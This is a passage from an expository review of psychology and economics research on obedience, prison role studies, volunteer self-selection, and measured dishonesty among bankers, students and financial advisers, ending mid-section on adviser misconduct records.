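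Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, gave people more time and privacy to refuse than Milgram had. (Philip Zimbardo had earlier run the Stanford prison experiment.) They tested 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam, one at a time. A stern experimenter asked each student for the names of a few fellow students, then described research in which six people had spent time in complete isolation. All six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, and the researchers had refused. The experimenter said he now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive to isolation.

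The experimenter asked each student to write a message persuading the people they had named to take part in the isolation study. The message had to be enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the dangers. He left the student alone for three minutes to think, then took them to another room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee, and left for seven minutes. Anyone who thought the study was unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously. The experimenter did not repeatedly prod students to comply, and they could withdraw without penalty.

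Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message and reported nothing, 21 (14.1%) refused to write it, and 14 (9.4%) reported the study to the committee. Nine of those 14 had also written the message, so 123 students (83%) did what the experimenter wanted. Some may have felt safe writing it because the committee had not yet approved the study and might still stop it.

The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only 3.6% said they would obey, while 31.9% said they would refuse and 64.5% said they would report the experimenter. They thought other students at their university would be more likely to obey, but still put the figure at only 18.8%. Actual obedience was far higher than these predictions, even though the victims would have been the participants' own friends, which ought to have made refusal easier.

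Some of the gap may come from the question itself. Asking people what they would do in a situation hints that something is wrong with it, while the students in the laboratory had to notice this without help. The predictions also came from different people than those tested, so nobody knows whether students who expected to refuse would have been more likely to do so. But even if all employees sincerely say they would report wrongdoing, their company has learned little about how many of them will.

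After the task, the participants completed a questionnaire on six traits, including honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. They also made a series of choices that showed how much they cared about other people's gains as well as their own. Neither measure distinguished between those who obeyed, refused or reported. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange suggest that the setting may have overwhelmed individual differences. They also warn that few people refused or reported, and that detecting differences well would have taken more than 250 participants. By the rule above, a study of 149 people has a good chance of finding a correlation of .23 but could easily miss one of .15. The result is therefore evidence against a strong effect of honesty on obedience, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

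Honesty may matter more when nobody is asking a person to take part in the wrongdoing. In one laboratory game, 88 of 111 participants playing managers kept money meant for charity. Their employees could report them, at a cost to both, and 33 did so. Honesty-humility strongly predicted which employees reported. Workplace surveys also found a larger role for character. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which concern for others and loyalty were the main factors linked to whistleblowing. People who tried to guess the results expected organisational features to matter much more than they did. However, these surveys rely on what people say about themselves, and someone who has reported an employer has good reason to describe the decision as moral.

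Students who obeyed in Amsterdam tended to say that the experimenter had expected it or that it was simply the task, while those who refused said they felt responsible. This fits Milgram's agentic state. But in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) told people to shred live beetles in a coffee grinder that secretly left the insects unharmed. In their second experiment, people who complied reported feeling more responsible when they thought they had shredded beetles than when they had destroyed other objects. Obedient people may therefore feel responsible for what they did and still explain it by pointing to the person who gave the order.

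The wording of an order can also matter. In the first beetle experiment, 22 of 23 people complied when the experimenter just gave the instruction, but only 7 of 22 did when he added that the decision was theirs.

### What two other refusals can do

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo later tested traits and settings together in *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), with 600 students at the University of Palermo. They used a similar request but made the experimenter more obviously cynical. He said his career mattered more to him than the participants' safety, and he planned to publish the student's message in the university newspaper. The researchers randomly assigned 100 students to each of six versions of the experiment.

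| Version | Refused to write the message |
|---|---|
| Student only reads about the situation and predicts their own response | 86% |
| Two other students object and refuse in the same room | 76% |
| Experimenter also demands attendance at a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Student has just refused an unethical request from a professor | 42% |
| Experimenter mentions that the previous student refused | 26% |
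| Basic version | 21% |

Students who refused were on average less authoritarian, meaning less submissive to established authorities, less hostile to people those authorities target and less attached to convention. The figures imply a correlation of about .17, which most of the earlier experiments were too small to detect reliably. In the basic version, 21% of students refused. A student one standard deviation less authoritarian than average (roughly the typical distance from the average) would have had about a 28% chance of refusing. When two companions refused, 76% of students did too.

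The students completed the authoritarianism questionnaire after deciding whether to write the message, so defying an authority may have affected their answers. But the finding is consistent with the F-scale scores of Milgram's obedient men and, more loosely, with the political views of the French contestants. In these experiments, attitudes towards authority predicted refusal better than agreeableness or conscientiousness did, but still only weakly.

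Seeing the companions refuse influenced students, but hearing that an earlier student had refused had no significant effect. This may help explain why the lone objectors in Burger's experiment and the French studio had so little influence, but the comparison is inconclusive because the Palermo companions differed from them in several ways: there were two of them, they objected repeatedly, and they stayed beside the student during the decision.

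The results with long meetings suggest that refusal is not a reliable sign of good character, because an observer can mistake other motives for a moral stand. Far more students refused when the request would also take up their own time than when it would only endanger others. One said that the isolation research was useful and valuable, but gave the meetings as the reason for refusing. Another would have written the message if the two companions had not objected.

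### Nurses and a doctor on the telephone

In 1966, the American psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on obedience among nurses at work. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on their wards and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, promising to sign the order when he arrived. The researchers had invented the drug and left a box of harmless capsules on the ward, labelled with a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules barred nurses from taking such an order by telephone and from using a drug the hospital had not approved for the ward. None of the nurses knew the caller.

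Of the 22 nurses, 21 prepared the dose and were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them. About half said afterwards that they had noticed the dose was too high. When Hofling's team described the situation to other nurses and nursing students, nearly all said they would have refused. The students in Amsterdam and Palermo made similar predictions.

The nurses had chosen to care for the sick, and a hospital had trained and hired them to do it. Selection for a caring profession was evidently not enough to prevent this kind of obedience. Following doctors' orders is usually how a nurse helps patients, and a nurse who resisted most orders would do harm. The caller took advantage of that habit. Only one of the 22 nurses refused, so there was little variation in behaviour for differences in character to explain.

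In a 1977 experiment by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give an overdose of Valium ordered by a caller, a far smaller share than in Hofling's experiment. The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, which should have made the order more credible, but the nurses knew the drug well and were free to consult colleagues. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can recognise the danger without relying on a label, and concern for the patient then gives her a definite reason to refuse. Good intentions probably influenced these nurses' conduct more because they knew more, even if they cared no more about their patients than Hofling's nurses did.

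Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the chance to consult, so their result cannot show how much each change contributed. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the two reports. The Palermo experiment makes it plausible that having companions can have a large effect by itself, but the companions in that experiment had already refused. A nurse who asks a colleague for advice may instead be told that the doctor must know what he is doing.

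## The prison experiments at Stanford and for the BBC

Milgram's volunteers and Hofling's nurses each received an instruction, and the researchers recorded whether they carried it out. A prison guard has more discretion. He has a general duty to keep order, and he often decides for himself how to treat prisoners. In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo built a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University to find out what such a role would do to people with no history of cruelty.

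### Six days in a basement

Haney, Banks and Zimbardo (1973), in *A Study of Prisoners and Guards in a Simulated Prison*, wanted to test the belief that prisons are brutal because guards are sadistic or prisoners are lawless. Observing a real prison cannot settle this, because the effects of the prison cannot be separated from the character of the people in it. The researchers therefore set up a simulated prison and filled it with young men who seemed normal.

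Seventy-five men answered a newspaper advertisement offering $15 a day to take part in "a psychological study of prison life". The researchers chose the 24 who seemed most stable, most mature and least antisocial, then randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. One guard dropped out and two reserve prisoners stayed at home, which left 11 guards and 10 prisoners.

The Palo Alto police arrested the prisoners at home without warning. At the mock prison each man had to strip, then received a chain for one ankle and a smock with a number that replaced his name. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried wooden batons. Zimbardo acted as superintendent and an undergraduate, David Jaffe, as warden. They told the guards to keep a reasonable degree of order and forbade physical violence. The guards worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three and went home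 afterwards, while the prisoners stayed day and night.

Zimbardo wrote in 2004 that his guards repeatedly stripped prisoners naked, hooded and chained them, withheld food and bedding, and made them clean toilets with their bare hands. Some guards later had prisoners simulate sodomy. Five prisoners became so distressed that the researchers released them early. Zimbardo had planned to run the prison for up to two weeks but closed it after six days. The 1973 report called the guards' aggression "a 'natural' consequence of being in the uniform of a 'guard'".

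Part of this conclusion is secure because the men were assigned their roles at random. The two groups were similar, so differences in character are a poor explanation for why one humiliated the other. But if the guard role naturally produced cruelty, it did so in only a minority of the guards. In Zimbardo's own account, about a third were hostile and inventive in humiliating prisoners, while others were strict but fair, and a few did the prisoners small favours and never punished them.

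Personality tests given the day before the Stanford study did not predict which guards became cruel. But with only 11 guards, the researchers could reliably detect only a correlation of about .8 or higher, and hardly any personality test predicts conduct nearly that well. The result therefore leaves open whether character explained the differences between guards.

### What the staff told the guards

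The 1973 report stated that the guards received only minimal guidelines, so that their conduct would show their own reactions to the prison. But at their orientation meeting, Zimbardo told them they could create boredom, some fear and a sense that the staff controlled the prisoners' lives completely. He added, "We're going to take away their individuality in various ways." *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) quotes the speech from Zimbardo's 1989 video about the study, so this evidence was public long before the recent controversy.

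The French researcher Thibault Le Texier examined Stanford's archive and interviewed former participants. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), he reported that the staff had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners. In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* describes an 18-minute recording of Jaffe, the warden, meeting a reluctant guard, John Mark, and calls it perhaps the most revealing item in the archive. Haslam, Reicher and Jay Van Bavel conclude in *Rethinking the nature of cruelty* (2019) that the experimenters directly encouraged the guards to adopt their role and act tough.

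The guards also misunderstood the study's purpose. Haney and his colleagues wrote that the guards generally believed the research was about the prisoners. A guard who thought this could see himself as a research assistant whose job was to make the prison realistic. Dave Eshleman, the harshest guard, recalls in Stanford Magazine's *The Menace Within* that he planned his behaviour to give the researchers something to work with. He said this about 40 years later and had good reason to prefer this explanation to plain cruelty, but his account fits Haslam and Reicher's theory of engaged followership.

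In *Statement from Philip Zimbardo* (2018), Zimbardo replied that none of the criticisms offered substantial evidence against the study's main conclusion. He argued that Jaffe's request to Mark was mild compared with the pressure on guards in real prisons, who may be disciplined or dismissed if they hold back. He also accepted that the study might have weaknesses and that both personal and external factors shape behaviour, in a closing passage that Qubit's *Philip Zimbardo tételesen cáfolja, hogy manipulálta a stanfordi börtönkísérletet* (2018) gives in Hungarian.

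If superiors in real prisons push guards to be tough, a study in which superiors did the same may be realistic, but it cannot support the 1973 report's conclusion that the role alone was enough to make guards abusive. The coaching does little to restore confidence in character either, because encouragement from a superior is also part of the setting, and it apparently helped to turn some carefully screened young men into tormentors within days. The evidence from the archive is a reason to look for the cause in the people who define the role and say what they expect, rather than in the role itself. Without a second group of guards who received no coaching, nobody can say how much the coaching contributed.

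### A prison without a superintendent

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a prison study with the BBC in December 2001, and it aired the following year. They divided 15 men into five groups of three with similar personality scores, then randomly picked one man from each group to be a guard. The other ten were prisoners. The guards had better food and quarters than the prisoners and could punish them. Unlike Zimbardo, the researchers took no leadership role in the prison.

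The guards never united. Several felt uneasy about having power over others, and the guards disagreed about how to use it. The prisoners didn't unite at first either, because the researchers had told them that a prisoner could be promoted to guard. After one promotion, the researchers ruled out any more. The prisoners could now improve their position only by acting together, and they began to challenge the guards. On the sixth day, some prisoners broke out of their cells and the guards' authority collapsed.

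Prisoners and guards then agreed to run the prison together as equals. This arrangement soon began to fail because some men ignored its rules and its supporters were unwilling to discipline them. A group of former guards and prisoners planned to take over as new guards and impose a far harsher regime than the first. The researchers ended the study on the eighth day, before the group could do so.

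Haslam and Reicher conclude that a role governs people's conduct only when they identify with it, coming to see the role and its group as part of who they are. Identification can also lead people to resist the position they have been given, as the prisoners did. Haslam and Reicher think the harsh regime would have come from people who believed in it, without anyone having to conform blindly.

The BBC guards seem to have been considerate men who disliked giving orders, and none set out to oppress anyone. But their prison stopped working, the fairer system that replaced it had no way to enforce its rules, and by the end some participants wanted more authoritarian control. Reicher and Haslam think tyranny becomes attractive when groups fail. If they are right, individual members' scruples can leave an institution vulnerable to less scrupulous people.

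Zimbardo dismissed the study as reality television. He argued that people perform for viewers when they wear microphones and know that a national audience will watch them, as these men did. A guard on camera does have a reason not to bully anyone. But the cameras were there throughout, so they alone cannot explain why the same men moved from a weak hierarchy to equality and then towards a harsher hierarchy. The objection also applies to some extent to the Stanford experiment, where researchers filmed the guards and a guard could perform for the researchers.

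A larger problem is that the 15 men shared one prison, so each man's behaviour depended on the others and the study is a single case. It differed from the Stanford experiment in leadership, country, decade, promotion rule and publicity, so leadership alone may not explain the different results. The BBC guards show that a man can be a guard without becoming cruel. The evidence that identification with the role makes the difference is weaker, because the researchers did not control which guards identified with it.

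### Who answers an advertisement about prison life

An abstract of *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, the Stanford team's report by Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, claimed that choosing normal subjects had ruled out existing dispositions as an explanation for their behaviour. But the researchers could choose only among men who had applied after reading the words "prison life".

Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland tested whether those words attract a particular kind of person. *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007) reports the results, and their earlier manuscript, *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, gives the details. In 2004 they advertised in university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee for male students to take part in "a psychological study of prison life" at $70 a day, roughly the Stanford rate after inflation. At other universities they ran the same advertisement without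 the words "of prison life". They excluded 48 applicants who reported mental health problems, repeated antisocial behaviour or similar problems in their families, which left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other. All of these volunteers answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Prison study | Unnamed study |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Social dominance (support for some groups ruling others) | 2.6 | 2.0 |
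| Narcissism | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate people) | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Authoritarianism | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Empathy | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Altruism | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All seven differences were in the direction Carnahan and McFarland had predicted, equivalent to correlations of about .2 to .4. The differences in authoritarianism, empathy and altruism were statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient. The prison volunteers were not extreme people. When the researchers used the traits to guess which study each man had applied for, they correctly identified 57 of the 61 volunteers for the unnamed study but only 16 of the 30 for the prison study. The other 14 had profiles more like those of the volunteers for the unnamed study, and many may just have wanted the money.

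Applicants might have exaggerated their toughness to suit a prison study. To check this, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to fill in the questionnaire as if they were applying for one study or the other. The two groups of pretend applicants did not differ on any trait. Imagining an application is easier than making one, but this result makes it less likely that exaggeration explains the original differences.

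The random draw that decided who became a guard at Stanford made guards and prisoners alike on average, but it could not make either group resemble people who never applied. Suppose the guard role makes 60% of aggressive men cruel but only 10% of other men. If half the volunteers are aggressive, 35% of the guards will become cruel. If only a tenth of men in general are aggressive, the same role would make just 15% of them cruel. The prisoners would include as many aggressive men as the guards, but they would behave differently because they had no power to abuse anyone. A researcher who compared the two groups would correctly conclude that the role mattered, but would overestimate its effect on people in general.

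Nobody knows how far this happened in 1971. Attitudes to prison had changed by 2004, and the Stanford interviewers may have turned away the most aggressive applicants. Carnahan and McFarland also did not run a mock prison, so they could not observe whether their two groups would have behaved differently in one. They did find a hint of it in the Stanford data. The participants averaged about 4.57 on the F-scale, the measure of authoritarian attitudes that Elms had used, compared with 3.78 for the 2,099 people tested when researchers developed the scale. But the guards averaged 4.36 and the prisoners 4.78, so high authoritarianism cannot explain why the guards, rather than the prisoners, became abusive.

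Selection can also change a setting by bringing similar people together. Carnahan and McFarland suggest in the 2007 paper, as quoted in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, that such people may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse". A small average difference in aggression could then affect the group more than it would affect any member alone.

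They make a similar point about Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees in 2003. Zimbardo had likened those soldiers to his guards. According to their company commander, Charles Graner and Ivan Frederick, two ringleaders of the abuse, had asked to work in the part of the prison where it took place because they had experience as prison guards. The commander had no such experience and agreed. After Haney and Zimbardo criticised the volunteer study, McFarland and Carnahan argued in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009) that the Stanford study makes too little allowance for how people choose settings and are selected for them by others, both of which are normal in working life.

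### Whether psychology has been too pessimistic

In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) argues that social psychologists have built an unduly dark picture of human nature from studies like Zimbardo's. He accepts that situations influence people, but objects that researchers staged the classic studies and reported them selectively, and that journals, newspapers and textbooks then rewarded the most dramatic version. He also thinks pessimistic findings last because they give experts and institutions a justification for supervising and correcting everyone else.

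Some of the evidence supports him. Milgram's famous 65% obedience rate is well above the average across the versions of his experiment. Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a group deliberately gave wrong answers about the length of lines, are famous for showing that people go along with the group, but about 68% of participants' answers on those trials were independent.

Lönnqvist's measurement of textbooks is less convincing. In three introductory books, he found that chapters on negative topics such as prejudice and aggression had about four times as many pages as chapters on helping and cooperation. He counted conformity as negative, but conformity led most of the Palermo students to refuse an unethical request after two companions refused. More than three-quarters of each book fell into neither category. The ratio also cannot show bias without some idea of how many pages each topic deserves.

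He also treats the BBC study as a counterexample to Stanford, because coercion did not take hold and the men organised themselves on more equal lines. Since his article is about selective reporting, it should have included the plan for a harsher regime, which Haslam and Reicher describe as bringing the study close to recreating Stanford's tyranny.

The idea that pessimism serves institutions also fits Stanford poorly. Lönnqvist criticises psychologists for tracing social problems to defects in individuals, but the 1973 report criticised the same habit, objecting that officials punished rioters and suspended corrupt staff while leaving the prison system unchanged. Lönnqvist calls this part of his argument "interpretive rather than directly demonstrated", and his best example is training against unconscious bias, which has little to do with prisons. The market for dramatic findings also rewards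 articles that expose famous studies, so it gives readers no reason to believe one side over the other.

Later experiments are a better test, and they support one pessimistic claim more than the other. The Polish experiments again found high obedience to an authority who was present. There is much weaker support for the claim that a guard's uniform is enough to produce cruelty. Its main evidence comes from guards whose superiors encouraged them to be tough. When Reicher and Haslam left out that encouragement, their guards were very reluctant to act as guards.

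## Bank employees and the coin-toss test of honesty

The prison experiments gave people roles they had never held and followed them for a few days. Most working adults chose their role and have held it for years. So if bankers behave dishonestly, banking may have made them dishonest, or dishonest people may have gone into banking. In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Michel Maréchal, a professor at the University of Zurich, calls this the key question about ethics in finance. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tried to answer it in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* with an experiment on 128 employees of a large international bank, who averaged more than eleven years of professional experience.

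### How a private coin toss measures lying

Each employee tossed a coin ten times with nobody watching and reported the results online. They knew in advance whether heads or tails would win about $20 per toss, so a liar could claim up to $200. To get the money, they had to report at least as many wins as someone the researchers had picked from a pilot study.

Nobody can tell from these reports whether a particular person lied. An honest person has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more wins, so about three people in a group of 61 honest people would do so. On average, one honest person in 1,024 will win all ten tosses.

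Lying can be detected only from the group's total. A fair coin wins half the time, and people have no reason to report a win as a loss. If people report a share c of their losing tosses as wins, the share of wins they report will be 1/2 + c/2, so c is twice the reported share minus 1. One group of 61 bank employees reported 58.2% wins, according to University of Chicago Magazine. This gives c = 2 × 0.582 - 1 = 0.164, so they lied about roughly 16% of the tosses they lost.

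Chance is a poor explanation for this result. The group reported about 355 wins in 610 tosses, when a fair coin would give about 305. If everyone had been honest, a surplus at least that large would occur about once in 30,000 repeats of the experiment.

The number of liars is harder to work out, because different patterns of lying can produce the same group average. If every liar claimed ten wins, about 16% of the group lied. If each liar reported only half of their losses as wins, about 33% did. The difference matters to an employer, because a few employees who lie as much as they can are a different problem from a third of the staff exaggerating.

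### Bankers who had just been thinking about work

Before the coin tosses, the researchers randomly assigned each employee to answer questions about either work or leisure. The work questions included which bank they worked at and how long they had been in banking, and the leisure questions included their favourite activity. Psychologists call this technique priming, which means bringing an idea to mind to see whether it changes what people do next.

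The 61 employees who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2% of their tosses. The 67 who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6%, which is close enough to half to be chance. By the same formula, the leisure group lied on about 3% of their losing tosses.

Everyone in both groups had chosen to work in banking, and the same bank had hired them. Because the groups were assigned at random, as at Stanford, a difference in character is a poor explanation for the gap between them. The design can therefore separate the effects of the role from the kind of people who take it.

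But the experiment compared the effects of thinking about work and thinking about leisure for a few minutes, not the effect of a career in banking. If years at a bank had made people less honest everywhere, both groups would have changed equally and the comparison would not have shown it. Every participant also answered questions about either work or leisure, so thinking about leisure might have made people more honest, rather than thinking about work making them less honest.

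Cohn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 employees of other banks, whose results did not differ significantly from those of the first 128. They also tested 133 people in other industries, and questions about work did not make them less honest. If anything, Collins's *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* reports, those asked about work claimed 3 percentage points fewer wins than those asked about leisure. The researchers concluded that unwritten norms at the banks whose employees they tested tended to tolerate or encourage dishonesty. They stressed that their results did not show that bankers are dishonest people, or that the whole industry has such norms.

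Collins draws a different lesson from the same data. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) gives the overall share of wins reported by employees from other industries as 57.8%. That is almost the same as the 58.2% for bankers who had been thinking about work. The bankers who had been thinking about leisure were unusual because they hardly lied at all. Perhaps banks had attracted or hired unusually honest people, and a reminder of work brought them down to the ordinary level. If so, someone who judged these bankers by their behaviour outside work would have expected too much of them at work. But 67 people are a small group, and their honesty may partly have been luck.

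The evidence on why the reminder mattered is mixed. Bankers who had been thinking about work gave more materialistic answers to a later question, and bankers who gave more materialistic answers reported slightly more wins (a correlation of .24). The researchers also paid a separate group of 142 bankers to predict how many wins bank employees would report. If thinking about work reminded bankers that everyone in banking cheats, it should have raised these predictions, but it did not.

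Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, questioned whether the reminder had worked through banking's norms. Questions about a bank job may also make people think of money, or of the public stereotype of the greedy banker. The experiment with other industries does not rule out these explanations, because questions about a factory job, for example, would not bring the same things to mind.

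### The replication and the banks that declined

Rahwan and colleagues ran the same task in 2015 and 2016 with employees of two commercial banks, one in Asia-Pacific and one in the Middle East. They also tested a broad sample of workers outside banking and two groups of financial regulators. The table shows the share of tosses that each group reported as wins, with the 2014 result for comparison.

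| Participants | After questions about leisure | After questions about work |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bankers, 2014 study | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 620 bankers, Asia-Pacific | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| 148 bankers, Middle East | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| 242 workers outside banking, Asia-Pacific | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| 67 financial regulators, Middle East | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| 205 financial regulators, Europe | 52.6% | 52.2% |

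None of the differences in the new samples was statistically significant. The largest was among workers outside banking, which fits poorly with the idea that banking has an especially corrupting culture. The regulators reported close to the share of wins expected if they were honest, whether or not they had been thinking about their work. They may have been honest before they became regulators, or the job may have made them honest. The experiment can't show which, because reminding them of the job made no clear difference.

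FORRT's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the replication as failed, but the two studies disagree less than this suggests. The difference between the two groups of bankers corresponds to a correlation of about .18 in the original study and .03 in the two new banks together. By the rule for detecting correlations given earlier, a study of 128 people needs a true correlation of about .25 to have a good chance of finding it. When a study that small finds a significant effect, the estimate is often too high. The gap between the two studies' estimates could also be due to chance. Averaging all 896 bankers, with more weight on the more precise study, gives a rise of about 2 percentage points in reported wins after thinking about work, and the true effect could easily be zero.

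The new experiment also offered less money, with a maximum win of about $140 instead of $200. By mistake, bankers had to report more wins than a colleague to qualify for the money, while in the original they only had to match the other person. It's also uncertain whether the questions about work brought banking to mind in the Middle East. To check, the researchers asked participants to complete words with missing letters, such as one ending in "ock". Of the 71 bankers there who had answered the questions about work, only two wrote "stock" and 47 wrote "clock". In the Asia-Pacific bank, the questions did lead people to write more banking words, but they did not significantly increase lying.

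Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied in *Nature* that selective participation may have undermined the replication, because banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let researchers test their staff. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and that only the two commercial banks agreed. Sloat's *Do dishonest people become bankers, or does banking make them dishonest* quotes a lawyer who helped with recruitment as saying that banks worried the survey might expose weaknesses in their culture. Rahwan and her colleagues accept the problem, and said in their paper that they expected only banks with a sound culture to have taken part.

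This is a good reason not to treat the replication as clearing the industry. Carnahan and McFarland had raised a similar concern about the individuals who volunteer for a prison study, and here whole organisations decided whether to take part. But the reply also narrows the original claim. If the effect appears only in banks with a bad culture, knowing that someone is a banker helps little in predicting how they will act unless we also know which bank employs them. Employees at the two banks that agreed to take part still lied about roughly 7% of their losses after thinking about leisure and 9% after thinking about work.

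Priming may have a clearer effect when the identity involves breaking rules. In an earlier study by Cohn, Maréchal and a colleague, prison inmates cheated more in a coin-tossing game when reminded of their criminal past. That study was still under review in 2014, and two of the three researchers who ran the banker experiment also worked on it, so it is not independent support. On present evidence, a brief reminder of an ordinary job has at most a small effect on honesty. The job itself could still have a large effect through targets, bonuses and managers, which a few questions about work cannot reproduce.

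### Who wants to work for the government

Priming experiments compare people who have already chosen the same occupation, so they don't test selection. To study selection directly, researchers need to measure honesty before people start work. Hanna and Wang did this with final-year students in India (*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, 2017), and Barfort, Harmon and colleagues did it with students in Denmark (*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, 2019).

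Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang tested 669 students at seven universities in Bangalore. Each student privately rolled a die 42 times and earned more for reporting higher numbers. With this many rolls, the researchers could estimate how much each student had cheated, although they couldn't prove that any one of them had. An honest student's rolls add up to 147 on average and exceed about 173 only once in a hundred times. In the 2014 version of the paper, Hanna and Wang report that 34% of the students reported totals above that level.

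Hanna and Wang tested whether people who lie about a die for small sums are also dishonest at work. They gave the same task to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had recorded in random checks over two years. Nurses who reported totals above the median were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. The difference is modest, but it links a few minutes of behaviour in a game to misconduct in a real job. The nurses' answers to questions about their attitudes to bribery did not predict absence, perhaps because people can easily see which answers look good.

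The students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Students who were less generous in another task were also more likely to want one. If the same preferences determine who applies and who gets in, the Indian civil service draws on a somewhat less honest group than private employers do. Other researchers found no link between corruption in a game and wanting a public sector job among 60 Indonesian students, but their experiment was too small to rule out a modest one, and their game openly involved corruption.

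In Denmark the pattern was the opposite. Barfort and colleagues invited law, economics and political science students at the University of Copenhagen to guess the outcome of dice rolls for money. The students saw each roll before reporting their guess, so they could falsely claim to have guessed correctly. An honest guesser is right one time in six on average. If a student reports being right a share s of the time, the estimated share of wrong guesses they lied about is (s - 1/6) / (5/6). A student who claimed to be right half the time would have lied about an estimated 40% of their wrong guesses.

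Barfort and colleagues estimate that 14% to 17% of the students barely cheated and 17% to 23% cheated almost every time. The students came from the same three fields at one university, in a country that regularly ranks as the least corrupt in the world. A country can therefore have honest institutions without uniformly honest people. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices had cheating rates 10 percentage points lower than the others. Because cheating rates varied so much between students, this difference corresponds to a correlation of at most about .13.

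### Why the two countries differ

In Hanna and Wang's model, a person prefers a government job if k + g(P, C) > f(A). Here k is the government wage and f(A) is the private wage, which rises with the person's ability, A. The term g(P, C) is what the person gets from the government job besides the wage. It grows with their desire to serve the public, P. It also grows with their willingness to cheat, C, because a corrupt official can take bribes or collect pay for days not worked.

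In a country with a lot of corruption, a government job is worth more to someone willing to cheat. In Denmark, officials have less opportunity to profit from corruption and public jobs pay less than private ones, so a student who cares mainly about money will tend to choose a law firm or a bank. That leaves public administration to people who want it for other reasons. On this account, dishonest students in both countries go where they expect to make the most money, which depends on each country's institutions.

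The Danish data support this explanation. Students who said pay was especially important in a job cheated more and were less interested in public service. The reverse was true of students who gave more money away in another task. Controlling for these two measures reduced the link between honesty and wanting a public career by 30%. Either most of the link has some other source, or the two measures captured motives only roughly. When the researchers asked students to choose between jobs at different hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students.

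This complicates the common advice to pay officials more so that they have less need of bribes. Higher pay may reduce the temptation for people already in the job, but it may also attract applicants who care more about money. The Danish result doesn't show which effect is larger, and it comes from students choosing between imaginary salaries. It also doesn't show what a pay rise would do in India, where some dishonest applicants may already be counting on bribes.

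CPH Post's *Finance sector attracts dishonest students, study finds* (2019) presents the Danish results as evidence about finance. The results give reason to suspect that banks in Denmark start with a less honest pool of applicants. But the same may not be true elsewhere, because the bankers in the 2014 experiment reported close to the honest share of wins when they had been thinking about leisure. The Danish students also said only which jobs they wanted, and employers decide whom to hire. Employment records are needed to study who commits misconduct after joining a financial firm.

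If honest people prefer honest institutions, a clean civil service may partly sustain itself by attracting recruits who would have behaved well with little supervision, and a corrupt one by attracting people who expect to profit from it. Staff honesty would then be partly a result of how the institution already behaves, as well as a cause of how it behaves next. However, honest recruits don't guarantee an honest institution. Since 2015, Danish prosecutors have charged public employees with taking bribes from Atea, an IT company that wanted an advantage in bidding for government contracts. The bribes were mostly trips and discounts on equipment, worth between $1,000 and $50,000. By 2018 the courts had convicted more than ten senior employees, including some from the foreign ministry, the city of Copenhagen and the state railways.

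## Misconduct records of financial advisers and executives

The United States publishes the employment and disciplinary history of its financial advisers, so researchers can follow individuals across years and employers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these histories to study about 1.2 million people who worked as advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted an adviser as having a misconduct record if, for example, a customer had won a settlement or a regulator had made a final ruling against them. They excluded pending complaints and those the adviser had defeated.

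In their 2016 draft, 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record, and an adviser had a 0.60% chance of committing a new offence in any one year. The most common complaints were that an adviser had sold unsuitable investments or misstated or left out important facts. The median settlement was $40,000, more than half the net worth of the median American household.

### Repeat offenders

Of the advisers with a record, 38% had two or more offences, which is more than bad luck would explain. Egan and colleagues assume that an adviser works for another 11.25 years after a first offence. With a risk of 0.6% a year, the chance of at least one more offence in that time would be 1 - (1 - 0.006)^11.25, or 6.55%.

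Egan and colleagues found that, among advisers at the same firm in the same county and year, those with an earlier offence were 2.4 percentage points more likely to commit a new one. That makes them about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, and differences between employers do not explain it. An adviser's record covers years of dealings with clients, so it benefits from the averaging that Epstein described.

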